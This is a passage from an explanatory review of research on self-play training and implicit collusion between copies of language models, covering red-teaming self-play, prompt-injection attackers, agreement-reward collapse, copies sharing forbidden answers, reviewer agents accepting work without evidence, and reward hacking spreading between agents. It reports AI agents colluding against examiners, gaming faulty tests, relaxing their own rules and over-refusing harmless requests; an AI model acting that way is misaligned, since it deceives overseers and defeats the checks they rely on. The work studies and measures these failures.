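Cooperative games are harder to test this way, because an adversarial partner can ruin the score by doing nothing. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) therefore requires the adversary to play in a way that would work well with some partner. In the cooking game Overcooked, a policy that scored 240 with its copy scored 4.6 with such an adversary. The low score could come from a convention the adversary doesn't share, a blind spot in the policy, or both. The policy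 wasn't colluding with its copy, because nobody outside the pair loses when two cooks work well together.

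## Language models that play both roles in their own training

In Go, poker and Diplomacy, the rules determine who wins. Developers also train language models on less strictly defined games, in which one role writes a prompt or problem and the other responds. In some, the model attacks its own safety training and defends against the attacks, and in others it sets problems and then solves them. The score comes from a classifier, a computer program or the model's own answers, and the choice of score determines whether the two roles can gain by cooperating.

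### Attacking and defending with the same weights

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called Self-RedTeam. In each round, a model plays the attacker and rewrites a request to make it harder for a safety-trained model to handle. The same model then plays the defender and answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate classifier judges whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused. Half of the original requests are harmful and half are harmless, because the defender must also learn not to refuse harmless ones.

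The defender earns reward for giving a harmless answer, and for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. The attacker gets the negative of these rewards. Each role also gets a bonus for using the required format, and the attacker gets another for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless requests harmless. These bonuses make the total reward vary, but neither role can help the other earn them, so the two copies have nothing to gain by cooperating.

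Liu, Jiang and colleagues started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training, which gave harmful answers to 99.1% of adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak collection. Self-play combined with training on ordinary chat examples reduced this rate to 24.0%, compared with 43.2% for a defender trained on a fixed set of prompts and the same chat examples. Self-play also produced more varied attacks than training an attacker against a fixed defender. However, on XSTest, another safety benchmark, the self-play model refused fewer plainly worded harmful requests than the model trained on fixed prompts (81.4% versus 87.1%).

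### A defender that refuses everything

Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that if self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt. The proof uses a simplified reward for the defender: −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a refusal, and zero or more for any other safe answer. If some prompt led to an unsafe answer, the attacker could send it every time and hold the defender's reward to −1. The defender would then do better by refusing everything, so the two policies would not be in equilibrium.

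However, a safe answer may not be useful. La Malfa and colleagues show that a defender that refuses every prompt can also be part of an equilibrium. This defender earns zero whatever the attacker does, and it can't gain by answering if the attacker sends only prompts for which no answer can earn more than zero. An ideal defender, which refuses harmful requests and helps with everything else, is also in equilibrium with an attacker that sends only harmful prompts.

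All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same payoff, which is zero here, although the paper describes these two as having the lowest and highest payoffs for the defender. The two defenders differ only in how they treat harmless prompts, which the attacker never sends, so the game gives the defender no reason to become the useful one.

This objection applies better to the simplified game than to the actual training. A quarter of the prompts in Self-RedTeam's training were harmless requests that went straight to the defender, and the defender lost reward by refusing them. A defender that could tell even some of these from harmful prompts would gain by answering them, so refusing everything would not be an equilibrium. After self-play without the chat examples, the model answered 91.8% of harmless prompts written to look like attacks. A version trained without private reasoning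 answered only 47.0%, so excessive refusal was still a problem in practice.

*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to conversations of several turns. It also shows that every attacker policy is a best response to a defender that always refuses, because all of them earn zero, so the attacker has no incentive to improve. An observer who saw weak attacks and perfect defences might suspect collusion between the two roles, but the attacker would gain nothing from it.

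### What sharing weights does to the two roles

La Malfa and colleagues have a second objection, which concerns the update. They write that using one model for both roles "can induce implicit coordination or collusion between roles". Let r be the defender's reward, y_A the attacker's prompt and y_D the defender's answer. Let π be the model's probability of producing a text, and E the average over many games. J_D and J_A are the average rewards of the two roles when both use the same weights. The paper gives the update as

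∇J_D + ∇J_A = E[r (∇log π(y_D | y_A) − ∇log π(y_A))].

The two sides are not equal. The game is zero-sum, so J_A is −J_D for any weights, and the left side is always zero. The full gradient of J_D includes the effect of the weights on the prompts as well as on the answers:

∇J_D = E[r (∇log π(y_D | y_A) + ∇log π(y_A))].

The right side of the paper's equation is the sum of the two roles' unilateral gradients, with only the answer term for the defender and only the prompt term for the attacker. A correct training program computes this sum. A model trained on the full gradients would learn nothing from the contest, but Self-RedTeam's defender clearly learned a great deal.

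La Malfa and colleagues also argue from the sign of the reward. When a defence succeeds, the update makes the safe answer more likely and the failed attack less likely. When an attack succeeds, the update makes the attack more likely and the answer less likely. They conclude that these changes conflict and leave the model in a "stagnant middle ground". But separate attacker and defender models would be rewarded and penalised in the same way, since any attacker should drop attacks that fail. Sharing weights does harm only if the weight changes that improve one role make the other worse, and we can't tell whether they do from the sign of the reward.

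A short calculation shows what would. Call the defender's unilateral gradient g_D and the attacker's g_A. A small step along their sum changes the defender's score against an unchanged attacker in proportion to

|g_D|² + g_D · g_A,

and the attacker's score against an unchanged defender in proportion to

|g_A|² + g_D · g_A.

Sharing weights affects each role's improvement only through the product g_D · g_A. This product has the same sign as the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. If both gradients have length 1 and the cosine is −0.5, each role improves at half the speed it would if trained alone. If the attacker's gradient has length 0.4 instead, the defender improves at 80% of the speed it would alone and the attacker gets slightly worse. Training can therefore weaken an attacker even though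 every part of the update is correct and nothing rewards the attacker for going easy on the defender.

La Malfa and colleagues' remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the original model and trains a separate adapter (a small set of extra weights) for each role. The two roles' gradients then change different weights, so their product is zero by construction. The roles still affect each other, because the defender trains on the attacker's prompts.

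*Reflections and Fragments* compares the two roles' gradients numerically. The gradients conflicted when a single model learned both roles, but not when each role had its own adapter, as the design guarantees. More informatively, the conflict reappeared when the researchers projected the adapters' updates back into the main model's weights. This suggests that attacking and defending require conflicting changes to the same weights. The result is evidence of interference between the two tasks and provides no evidence of a common interest between the roles.

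### Why the shared-weight attackers were weak

La Malfa and colleagues compared the two designs by training Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each attacker received 100 harmful requests, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the defender gave substantial harmful help.

| Attacker | Defender | Success at 3B | Success at 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Original model | 18% | 9% |
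| Separate adapters | Original model | 35% | 24% |
| Shared weights | Separate adapters | 6% | 6% |
| Separate adapters | Shared weights | 17% | 18% |

The attacks on the original model give a fairer comparison, because both attackers face the same opponent. The differences of 17 and 15 percentage points are nearly three standard errors, counting only the uncertainty from using 100 prompts. In the cross-play results, both the attacker and the defender change between rows, so a higher figure could mean a stronger attacker, a weaker defender or both.

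The shared-weight attackers were weak even against a defender that had not trained with them, so they had lost, or never gained, the ability to attack well in general. This is consistent with collusion, since a model that learned to attack its copy weakly might also attack other defenders weakly, but the game gives the attacker no reward for doing so, because it loses whatever the defender gains. Whenever the attacker tried a stronger attack, its part of the update would have reinforced that attack.

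Interference explains the weakness better. The clearest sign comes from the original Self-RedTeam experiments, where Liu, Jiang and colleagues found that the attacker at one of eight final checkpoints sometimes refused to write attacks, though for fewer than 10% of requests. The defender learns to refuse harmful requests, but doing so is useless to an attacker. The researchers tentatively attribute the refusals to the shared weights and regard them as a safety benefit, since they make the finished model harder to misuse.

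General damage to the model is another possible cause of the weaker attacks. The shared-weight method changed all of the model's weights, while the adapters added about 1% to 3% more weights and left the original ones unchanged. At 3B, average accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 67.1% with shared weights, but only to 73.8% with adapters. A qualitative analysis by GPT-5.4 found that the 3B shared-weight attacker often wrote comments about the task instead of an attack. The 7B version usually produced a coherent attack, and its reasoning score fell less, from 85.0% to 81.8%, but its attacks were still much weaker. Lost ability could therefore explain much of the gap at 3B but probably not all of it at 7B. Training a single adapter for both roles would separate the effect of sharing weights from the effect of changing all of them.

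The results for defenders are more mixed. The separate-adapter defender resisted harmful prompts better than the shared-weight defender on all seven measures at 3B, on three at 7B (with one tie), and on only two at 14B. At 14B, for instance, adversarial WildJailbreak prompts succeeded 70.6% of the time against the separate-adapter defender and 66.1% of the time against the shared-weight one.

This trend also fits interference or lost ability, because a larger model has more capacity to keep two roles apart. A reason to collude would not obviously disappear as the model grew. But the evidence is limited, because the comparison depends partly on which settings La Malfa and colleagues chose. They tried several adapter sizes and training lengths, and the 7B model's output collapsed into nonsense under one of the settings.

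### Attackers with other opponents and other rewards

OpenAI has used the same idea on a far larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against a varied population of defender models that were learning at the same time. They call this self-play, although the attacker's opponents are other models. The variety was meant to teach the attacker to look for each defender's particular weaknesses instead of overfitting to one opponent's quirks. The attacker's main task was prompt injection, which means planting text in material an AI agent reads so that the agent follows an outsider's instructions.

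GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human experts in scenarios from a 2025 competition, and it succeeded against models it had not encountered in training. OpenAI then used it to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's success shows that an attacker that learns alongside its defenders can become very strong. It is weaker evidence about the effect of sharing weights, because GPT-Red had far more computation than Self-RedTeam and could test its attacks repeatedly before submitting one.

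GPT-Red's rewards are not strictly zero-sum. The attacker is rewarded for a valid attack that succeeds, and the defender for both resisting the attack and completing its original task. Because the defender must do both, a successful attack always reduces its reward. If completing the task were enough for full reward, both roles could be rewarded whenever an attack succeeded without disrupting the task. The attacker would then learn to look for such attacks, and the defender would have no reason to resist them.

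The training game in *Reflections and Fragments* does contain a joint gain. A judge gives each conversation a score for progress towards the harmful goal, which the attacker gains and the defender loses. The judge also gives a verdict, and each role gets a further reward that depends on it. The paper reports the average of the two roles' rewards for each verdict. Doubling these figures gives the joint return:

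| Verdict | Joint return |
|---|---|
| The attack succeeds | 0 |
| The attack partly succeeds | 0.20 |
| The defender refuses a real attack | −0.30 |
| The attacker poses no real threat | −1.00 |

The two roles earn their highest joint return when an attack partly succeeds, 0.50 more than they earn from a refusal, although the designer wants a refusal. Giving the roles separate adapters does not remove this gain, because it comes from the reward rather than the weights. Whether settling for partial success is an equilibrium depends on each role's own reward, so it cannot be determined from the joint return alone. The paper proves a limit on the effect. At any equilibrium of this game, neither role could gain more than 0.60 by deviating if the rewards were made exactly zero-sum. The paper misstates this limit as 0.50, but it is the difference between the highest and lowest averages of the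 two roles' rewards, which are 0.10 and −0.50.

The researchers added these verdicts because a defender that refuses an attack that poses no real threat looks as successful as one that refuses a real attack. A score that ignores the difference would credit the defender for the attacker's failure. With the separate verdict, an attacker that goes easy on the defender loses reward and shows up in the records.

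Both the attackers and the defenders became stronger against opponents they had not trained with, so the trained models do not seem to have settled for partial success. On 100 held-out harmful requests, counting only full successes, the original Qwen3.6 attacker succeeded against the original defender 17% of the time. The trained attacker raised this to 29%, and the trained defender lowered it to 7.7%. For Gemma 4, the rate was 63% at first, 74.3% with the trained attacker and 48.5% with the trained defender. However, some of the defenders' improvement came from refusing more often in general. On WildJailbreak, Gemma's refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.1% to 10.6%.

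### When samples from one model grade each other

The gain from cooperating is much larger when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself. Checking an answer against the real world can be difficult or expensive, so some developers sample several answers to each problem and reward the ones that match each other. This agreement reward needs no answer key, and it often works because a model's most common answer tends to be right more often than a single sample.

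*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng et al., 2026) studies this reward in a game between a task-setter and a solver. A single model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B-Base, plays both roles. The task-setter writes a short Python program and an input for it, and the solver makes 16 predictions of what the program will print. With a grounded reward, a prediction earns 1 if it matches the program's actual output and 0 otherwise. With the agreement reward, it earns the fraction of the 16 predictions that match it, including itself.

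The agreement reward turns the 16 samples into players in a coordination game. If all 16 give the same answer, each receives a reward of 1, whether or not the answer is right. A sample that gives a different answer receives 1/16, even if it is the only correct one. Every unanimous answer is therefore an equilibrium with the same reward.

The equilibrium the solver reaches depends on where it starts. An answer that the model gives with probability p earns (1 + 15p)/16 on average. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.3 and a common mistake has a probability of 0.4, the correct answer earns about 0.34 and the mistake about 0.44. The update therefore makes the mistake more common, which raises its reward further. Once all the samples agree, they all earn the same reward, so the update no longer changes the solver.

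Assigning credit correctly doesn't prevent collusion here. Each sample gains as much from moving towards the others as from the others moving towards it, so the joint gradient is exactly twice the unilateral gradient. A correct update therefore leads straight to the joint gain, whereas in the draw-bonus game it led the copies away from it.

Agreement on a wrong answer fits the definition of implicit collusion. The samples raise their joint return without exchanging messages, and this harms the designer, who ends up rewarding wrong answers. The agreement is also a convention, because any answer earns the reward if all the samples give it. The convention is harmless only if the agreed answer is correct. With a grounded reward, the same mistake would be a shared blind spot, because the samples would earn nothing by agreeing on it.

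### How the task-setter can profit too

The task-setter in Pu and colleagues' experiments earns 1 minus the fraction of the solver's answers that are correct. With a grounded reward, the solver earns the fraction that are correct. The two rewards then add up to 1 on every problem, so the game is constant-sum and the two roles can't increase their combined reward by cooperating.

If the solver's grounded reward is replaced with agreement, the two roles' total reward is no longer constant. It becomes 1 plus the difference between the solver's agreement and its accuracy, so this difference is how much more the two roles receive together than in the constant-sum version. Pu and colleagues call it the intrinsic-grounded gap and track it as a sign of collapse. If the solver always gives the same wrong answer, agreement is 1 and accuracy is 0, so both roles get the highest possible reward.

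Pu and colleagues also varied the task-setter's reward. In some runs, the task-setter was ungrounded, meaning that its reward was based on the solver's errors, judged against an output the task-setter had predicted. Third, they trained with and without a filter on the problems, which they call a data gate. With the gate on, a problem enters the training pool only if its program runs without error and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, any problem in a readable format can enter.

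They ran seven combinations in Python and repeated them in a small invented language with 15 operations on whole numbers, where a valid expression has exactly one result. The table gives accuracy on held-out problems, which before training was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the small language.

| Data gate | Task-setter | Solver's reward | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
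| On | Grounded | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Ungrounded | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In the two Python runs that rewarded agreement without a gate, the gap between agreement and accuracy rose to about 1.0 within roughly 200 training steps, meaning the samples agreed almost perfectly on answers that were almost always wrong. With the gate on, the gap stayed small, and the solver learned nearly as well from agreement as from executed programs.

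The gate probably works because it removes problems that have no right answer. If a program crashes or prints something different each time, no prediction is reliably correct, but the samples can still earn full reward by agreeing. A habit of giving a stock answer could begin on such problems and then spread to sound ones. On sound problems, the correct answer is more likely to be the most common one from the start. This explanation also fits the small language, where expressions can fail, for example by dividing by zero.

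Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the data matters more than the choice of reward. Their results support this in the settings they tested, but the gate that filters the data is a grounded check, because it executes every program. When the gate is on, a solver trained with an agreement reward therefore still benefits from outside information, even though it never sees a correct output. In many subjects where developers would most like to use an agreement reward, such as open-ended writing, no program could serve as the gate.

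### Two ways to collapse

The Python solver with a grounded reward also collapsed when the gate was off, but for a different reason. The task-setter filled the pool with programs whose output depended on things the solver couldn't predict, such as Python's randomised ordering of some collections. A task-setter rewarded for the solver's errors gets the maximum reward for an unpredictable program while the solver gets nothing, so this is not collusion.

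The small language helps separate the two causes because its valid expressions always have one result, so a task-setter can't write an ambiguous one. In this language, solvers with a grounded reward stayed close to their starting accuracy without the gate, while solvers with an agreement reward fell well below theirs. Ambiguous problems therefore seem to explain the collapse under the grounded reward, but the agreement reward causes a collapse even without them.

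In Python with an agreement reward and no gate, the solver unexpectedly collapsed faster with a grounded task-setter than with an ungrounded one. Pu and colleagues suggest that a grounded task-setter writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers converge more quickly. Another possible explanation is the task-setter's reward. A grounded task-setter gets the most reward when the solver's answers are wrong, so it learns to find problems on which the common answer is a mistake. The agreement reward then strengthens that mistake. An ungrounded task-setter compares the answers with its own prediction, which may also be wrong, so it targets the solver's mistakes less accurately.

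Neither explanation has been tested directly, and the effect may not be reliable. Pu and colleagues report no repeated runs. In the small language, the solver with the ungrounded task-setter ended with the lower accuracy, 0.18 compared with 0.38.

### How much bad data it takes

Pu and colleagues tested how strict the gate must be by letting through a fixed share of the programs it should have rejected, using an ungrounded task-setter and an agreement reward. Raising this leak from 0% to 5% widened the gap between agreement and accuracy in training from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on held-out problems fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was 0.651 with a 20% leak and 0.004 with a 40% leak.

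The gap therefore revealed the problem long before held-out accuracy did, and a broader score that averaged several kinds of problem was slower still. With a 40% leak, the model could no longer do the task it was training on, but the broader score was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. A developer who watched only that score would have missed the collapse, since the score fell below its starting value only at a 70% leak.

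Measuring the gap between agreement and accuracy requires a grounded check on at least some answers, but the developer doesn't have to use that check as the reward. Executing a small random sample of the programs would show whether the gap was growing. A gap alone doesn't prove that the agreement reward caused the errors, since a model can be consistently wrong before training begins, but growth in the gap during training is much stronger evidence.

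Pu and colleagues also trained a model with a strict gate for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. After 500 steps its accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a model that kept the strict gate. They interpret this as showing that loosening the gate is harmful even after training has stabilised. But a 5% leak from the start had barely reduced accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Differences between runs may account for part of the gap.

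### Rewarding the quality of the task

Task-setters can also start writing useless problems in systems that use other rewards. According to Pu and colleagues, Bailey and colleagues (2026) found that a problem-writing role learned to produce degenerate tasks that exploited the training objective. Bailey and colleagues' method, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third role, the Guide, which scores each problem for relevance. Pu and colleagues point out that the Guide influences the training update, while their own gate keeps bad problems out of the data, so a developer could use both.

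A relevance score given only to the task-setter discourages pointless problems without adding to the solver's reward. *Language Self-Play* (2025) adds a quality score to the rewards of both roles. This can keep the task-setter from winning with nonsense, but it also lets both roles gain together. If the contest is worth s to the solver and −s to the task-setter, and each also receives a quality score q, their joint return is 2q. The pair therefore does best by producing whatever the judge scores most highly.

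If the score tracks real quality, this is the cooperation the designer wants. If the judge overrates some style of exchange, both roles can score higher by adopting it, even though the designer gets a worse exchange. Suppose an honest exchange scores 0.6 and a polished but empty one scores 0.9. Switching to the empty one gives each role an extra 0.3, whoever wins the contest. Either role may be able to raise the score alone, so the empty exchange could be an equilibrium without any threat of punishment. This is harder to notice when the judge is also a copy of the model, because it may share the preferences that the other two copies are exploiting.

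## Copies of language models that were never trained together

Two copies of a language model start self-play with the same habits from earlier training. If they collude after self-play, detection requires establishing how much they would have colluded without self-play.

The natural baseline is the model before self-play, playing with its own copy in the same game and with the same prompt. If a trained model helps its copy cheat at 70% of opportunities and the starting model did so at 60%, self-play added about 10 percentage points. The starting model may also already do better with its copy than with other models, so its cross-play gap should be subtracted from the trained model's.

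Copies of the starting model can collude because they share defaults, meaning that they tend to make the same choice when given the same prompt. They can also learn to collude within the context, adapting to what they have seen in a conversation while their weights stay fixed. The instructions may also encourage collusion. Shared defaults show up in the first move, while learning within the context appears only later. The effect of an instruction should change when the instruction does.

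### Finding the same page

In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) gave up to 128 copies of a model the same four-round quiz. Each round asked for the share of workers in construction jobs in a different US state. The researchers made up the answers so that no model could know them from training, and put two of the four in each copy's private notes. In every round, half the copies had the answer.

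All the copies could write on a shared wiki, but it had no search function or list of pages, so a copy could read a page only by typing its exact title. In the prompt, the copies were told not to share answers or use anyone else's, and they were not told that the other participants were copies. To get a missing answer, a copy had to guess the title another copy had posted it under.

The collusion rate is the share of these opportunities in which a copy read the right answer on a page where another copy had written it, and then gave that answer. The average rate across five models was 17% with 2 copies, 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. With 128 copies, the rate ranged from 13% for Qwen3-32B to 93% for Gemma 3 27B. The third party is the examiner, who wanted to test each copy alone. The collusion is only partly implicit, because the copies choose the same page without exchanging messages but then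 share the answers there in writing.

Copies of the same model could pick the same title because they had the same defaults. In the first round, before any copy had seen a page, Qwen3-8B chose the state's name followed by "construction occupation share" 51% of the time. Gemma never chose that title, and chose "Construction Employment Share" 76% of the time. The probability of picking the same title was 0.30 for two Qwen3-8B copies, 0.64 for two Gemma copies, and only 0.05 for a Qwen3-8B copy and a Gemma copy.

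Larger groups collude more partly because a copy needs only one other copy to have posted the answer under the title it tries. If each of h copies has done so independently with probability π, the chance of finding the answer is

1 − (1 − π)^h.

With π = 0.2, this is 20% for one copy and 83% for eight. The measured rates rise more slowly, because a copy that tries an unusual title will probably find nothing, no matter how large the group is. Tan and colleagues estimated these probabilities from games between two copies, allowing for wrong guesses that copies posted. Their predictions for groups of 4 to 16 copies were typically within 2 percentage points of the measured rate.

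In all 11 combinations tested, groups that mixed Qwen3-8B and Gemma colluded less than the weighted average of the two pure groups. With two copies of each model, the collusion rate was 29.5% instead of the expected 44.5%. These models had never trained together, so a gap of this size can exist before any self-play.

Shared defaults can also hide collusion from a cross-play test. Two training runs that start from the same language model will probably keep many of its defaults, so policies from different runs may still choose the same page. In that case, a small cross-play gap would not show that they had stopped colluding.

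### What larger groups add

With 64 and 128 copies, the predictions from pairs were off by a median of 7 percentage points and were mostly too low. For 128 copies of Gemma, the predicted rate was 79% and the measured rate was 93%. In large groups, copies also respond to what they can see others have already done.

To test this, Tan and colleagues inserted a page from a game with 64 copies of Gemma into games with two. They then counted how often a copy that had read the page posted its own answer in the next round. The inserted page raised the rate from 20% to 63%, close to the 67% in the large group.

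Gemma's copies seem to have treated the notes as a sign that posting was normal, rather than posting to return a favour. In a further test, copies posted 42% of the time after reading the answer they needed, but 65% of the time after reading similar notes about a state that was no use to them in that round. This behaviour differs from the cooperation in repeated games that rests on rewards and threats.

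Precedent affected Qwen3-8B differently. In pairs, 72 copies had read a page that held only their own note, and 23 of them later stopped using the wiki and guessed the answers they lacked. None of the 28 copies that had seen another copy's note did so. In larger groups, copies were less likely to find only their own note on a page, and the share that stopped using the wiki fell from 23% in pairs to 1%.

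### How the prompt changes the baseline

The rule against sharing reduced collusion in many models but did not prevent it. In groups of 16, removing the rule raised the collusion rate in 8 of 14 models, lowered it in 2 and made no clear difference in 4. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 55%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 stayed near zero with or without the rule. Sharing answers is arguably ordinary cooperation when no rule forbids it, but the Opus 4.6 result shows that a model can be able to coordinate even if it never colludes while the rule is in place. If self-play made such a model less likely to follow the rule, collusion could rise sharply without the copies learning anything new about each other.

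Copies also colluded more when the prompt told them about each other. Groups of four Gemma copies colluded at 52% of opportunities when the prompt did not mention other copies, 61% when it mentioned "other instances of the same agent", and 79% when it called them "copies of you" with the same weights. In groups of 16 or more, collusion rates were about the same with either description. A developer who adds such a sentence to the prompt between the baseline and the final test could mistake its effect for that of self-play.

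Details that seem irrelevant can change the result. Removing one unused entry from Qwen3-8B's private notes raised the share of copies choosing the most popular title from 46.5% to 61.5%. Qwen3-32B colluded at 3.1% of opportunities on the researchers' own hardware and at 9.2% through an outside provider that stored the weights at lower precision. Its accuracy on a knowledge test was almost the same in both setups. To compare the starting model and the trained model fairly, researchers therefore have to run both in the same way.

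### Full cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma

A model may also cooperate with its copy because it cooperates with almost anyone. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. The prompt included the game's name, an instruction to maximise the model's own payoff, and the word "opponent" for the other player.

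When the models had to answer with one word, the three larger ones always cooperated with their copies, while Llama-3-8B almost always defected. Changing the wording changed this, although the incentives stayed the same:

| Description of the game | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named as the prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Not named, actions still called Cooperate and Defect | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
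| Not named, actions called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The larger models' cooperation therefore depended on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". This shared default probably comes from human text. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found an even stronger leaning towards cooperation inside the base version of Llama-3-8B, before it was trained to follow instructions.

Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of the cooperation. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos argue that the size of a correction in each model's last layer matches how much the model cooperates when it reasons. But they count Llama-3-70B as fully cooperative when it reasons step by step, although its score of 0.00 on their scale means it almost always defected.

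The larger models cooperated in every round, both with their own copies and with each other. Every pairing of a larger model with Llama-3-8B ended in mutual defection, so the larger model earned about 1 per round instead of the 3 it earned with its copy. The larger models were not favouring their copies, but responding to the 8B model's defections within the context. An investigator who used only the 8B model as the outside partner would find a large gap and might wrongly suspect that the copies were favouring each other.

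This dependence on the partner is not collusion, because nobody outside the pair loses when both players cooperate. It could become collusion if the players were firms and "cooperate" meant keeping prices high. A baseline test for such a market would need to use the market's own wording, since these models may behave quite differently when the word "cooperate" is missing.

### Accepting work without the evidence

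In some games, agents start by following the rules and learn to break them during the conversation. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a game by Shi and colleagues, in which two agents running on the same model check each other's work over ten episodes. In each episode, the agents complete separate tasks, exchange messages, and accept or reject each other's answers. The rule is that an agent may accept an answer only after receiving the complete log of the other's work. In the main version, the logs are too long to send, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject.

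The reward depends only on whether the verdicts are right. Both agents earn 10 points when a verdict accepts a correct answer or rejects an incorrect one. If the other agent's answer is correct with probability p, accepting it without evidence earns 10p points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p), so accepting earns more whenever p is above 1/2. The agents answered correctly about 87% of the time, so accepting without evidence earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting earned 1.3.

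Penalising the acceptance of bad work helps only if the penalty is large. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting an incorrect answer. Accepting without evidence then earns p − (1 − p)(1 + λ), and rejecting earns 1 − 2p. Accepting pays more when

p > (2 + λ) / (4 + λ).

At p = 0.87, the penalty has to exceed about 11 to make rejection the better choice. At p = 0.95, it has to exceed 36, so a penalty that works for one model may be too small for a more capable one.

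Untrained Qwen3.6-27B agents never accepted without the log in the first episode. After rejecting, they usually learned that the other agent's answer had been correct, so their verdict was wrong. In 78% of these cases, the agent wrote itself a note that relaxed the rule. After such a note, it accepted without the log in the next episode 72% of the time. By the end, both agents accepted in almost every episode. Over all ten episodes, both accepted without evidence 65% of the time. For the ten models in the original study, this rate on the same tasks ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

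This is mainly in-context learning, although the instructions contribute by telling the agents to maximise reward while obeying a rule that lowers it. A high rate over ten episodes would therefore be only a weak sign that self-play had an effect. Acceptance without evidence in the first episode would be a much stronger sign, because the untrained model never does this.

Luo and colleagues call it collusion when both agents accept. The pair gains at the expense of whoever relies on the checks, but neither agent needs the other's help. Each agent does better by accepting, whatever the other does, so a single reviewer checking strangers' work would have the same incentive. According to Luo and colleagues, Cahyono (2026) found that such agents keep accepting even after their partner is replaced.

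Their training method, PROVE, changes the reward used for the update but not the feedback within the game. A verdict given without the log now earns −1 for accepting and 0 for rejecting, whether or not the answer was correct. With the log, a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. The method also rewards each agent for solving its own task, because the same weights are used to solve tasks and to give verdicts.

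After training on 192 six-episode games, both agents accepted without evidence in 1% of episodes on new task sequences, down from 65%. They still solved 86.5% of their own tasks, compared with 87.0% before. Because the trained agents kept rejecting, they were told more than three times as often as before that a rejection was wrong. They wrote a note relaxing the rule after 32% of these messages, and accepted without the log after only 9% of those notes.

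The change did not depend on having a trained partner. A trained agent paired with an untrained one accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts. An untrained agent did so in 69.0% of its verdicts with a trained partner and 72.5% with an untrained one. The evidence comes from ten test sequences in one environment, where a program can check whether the log arrived, a check that many kinds of review lack.

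### Offers and examples from others

Some experiments offer agents a way to collude and record whether they take it. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* offered agents in four-player games either a private channel or private strategic advice, to share with one partner. The offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time.

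Here the instructions clearly encourage the behaviour, and the rates depend on them. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer described as unfair, but accepted the same tools 49% to 100% of the time when the wording was neutral. When the offer raised ethical concerns instead, none of the larger models accepted more than 16% of the time. The ten models that took the unfair tools also accepted 95% to 100% of offers of useful tools that were open to everyone, so their answers may reflect a tendency to accept any useful tool more than a tendency to collude.

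The agents also did not especially favour copies of their own model. GPT-4.1 chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner for 97% of the advice offers it accepted, but Claude refused, so those alliances never formed. Alliances did form among smaller models, and they harmed other players. In a bluffing card game, agents with a private channel challenged other players' claims 31% of the time, down from 98%, and their average score rose from 10 to 32 points per game. The condition with private advice measures obedience as well as collusion, because the advice included an instruction not to challenge their partner.

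Agents can also learn to cheat from one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and forbade them to cheat. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 33% in the first round of working in teams, before they had seen any teammate's work. A follow-up traced this difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

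After that, a teammate's example had more effect. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the conditions where it was tested. The cheating is not in itself collusion, because each agent can pass the faulty test alone.

The weights were fixed throughout, so the agents learned to cheat within the context. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect did not carry over to a new conversation, whereas a habit that self-play had trained into the weights would.

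## Match-fixing in sport: what results alone can reveal

A developer can compare a trained model with the same model before self-play, but someone investigating match-fixing has no such baseline and often has only the results. Economists therefore look for contests in which two competitors would jointly gain unusually much from fixing the result. If the results change in exactly those contests, and in the direction that benefits the pair, collusion becomes a plausible explanation.

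### The eighth win in sumo

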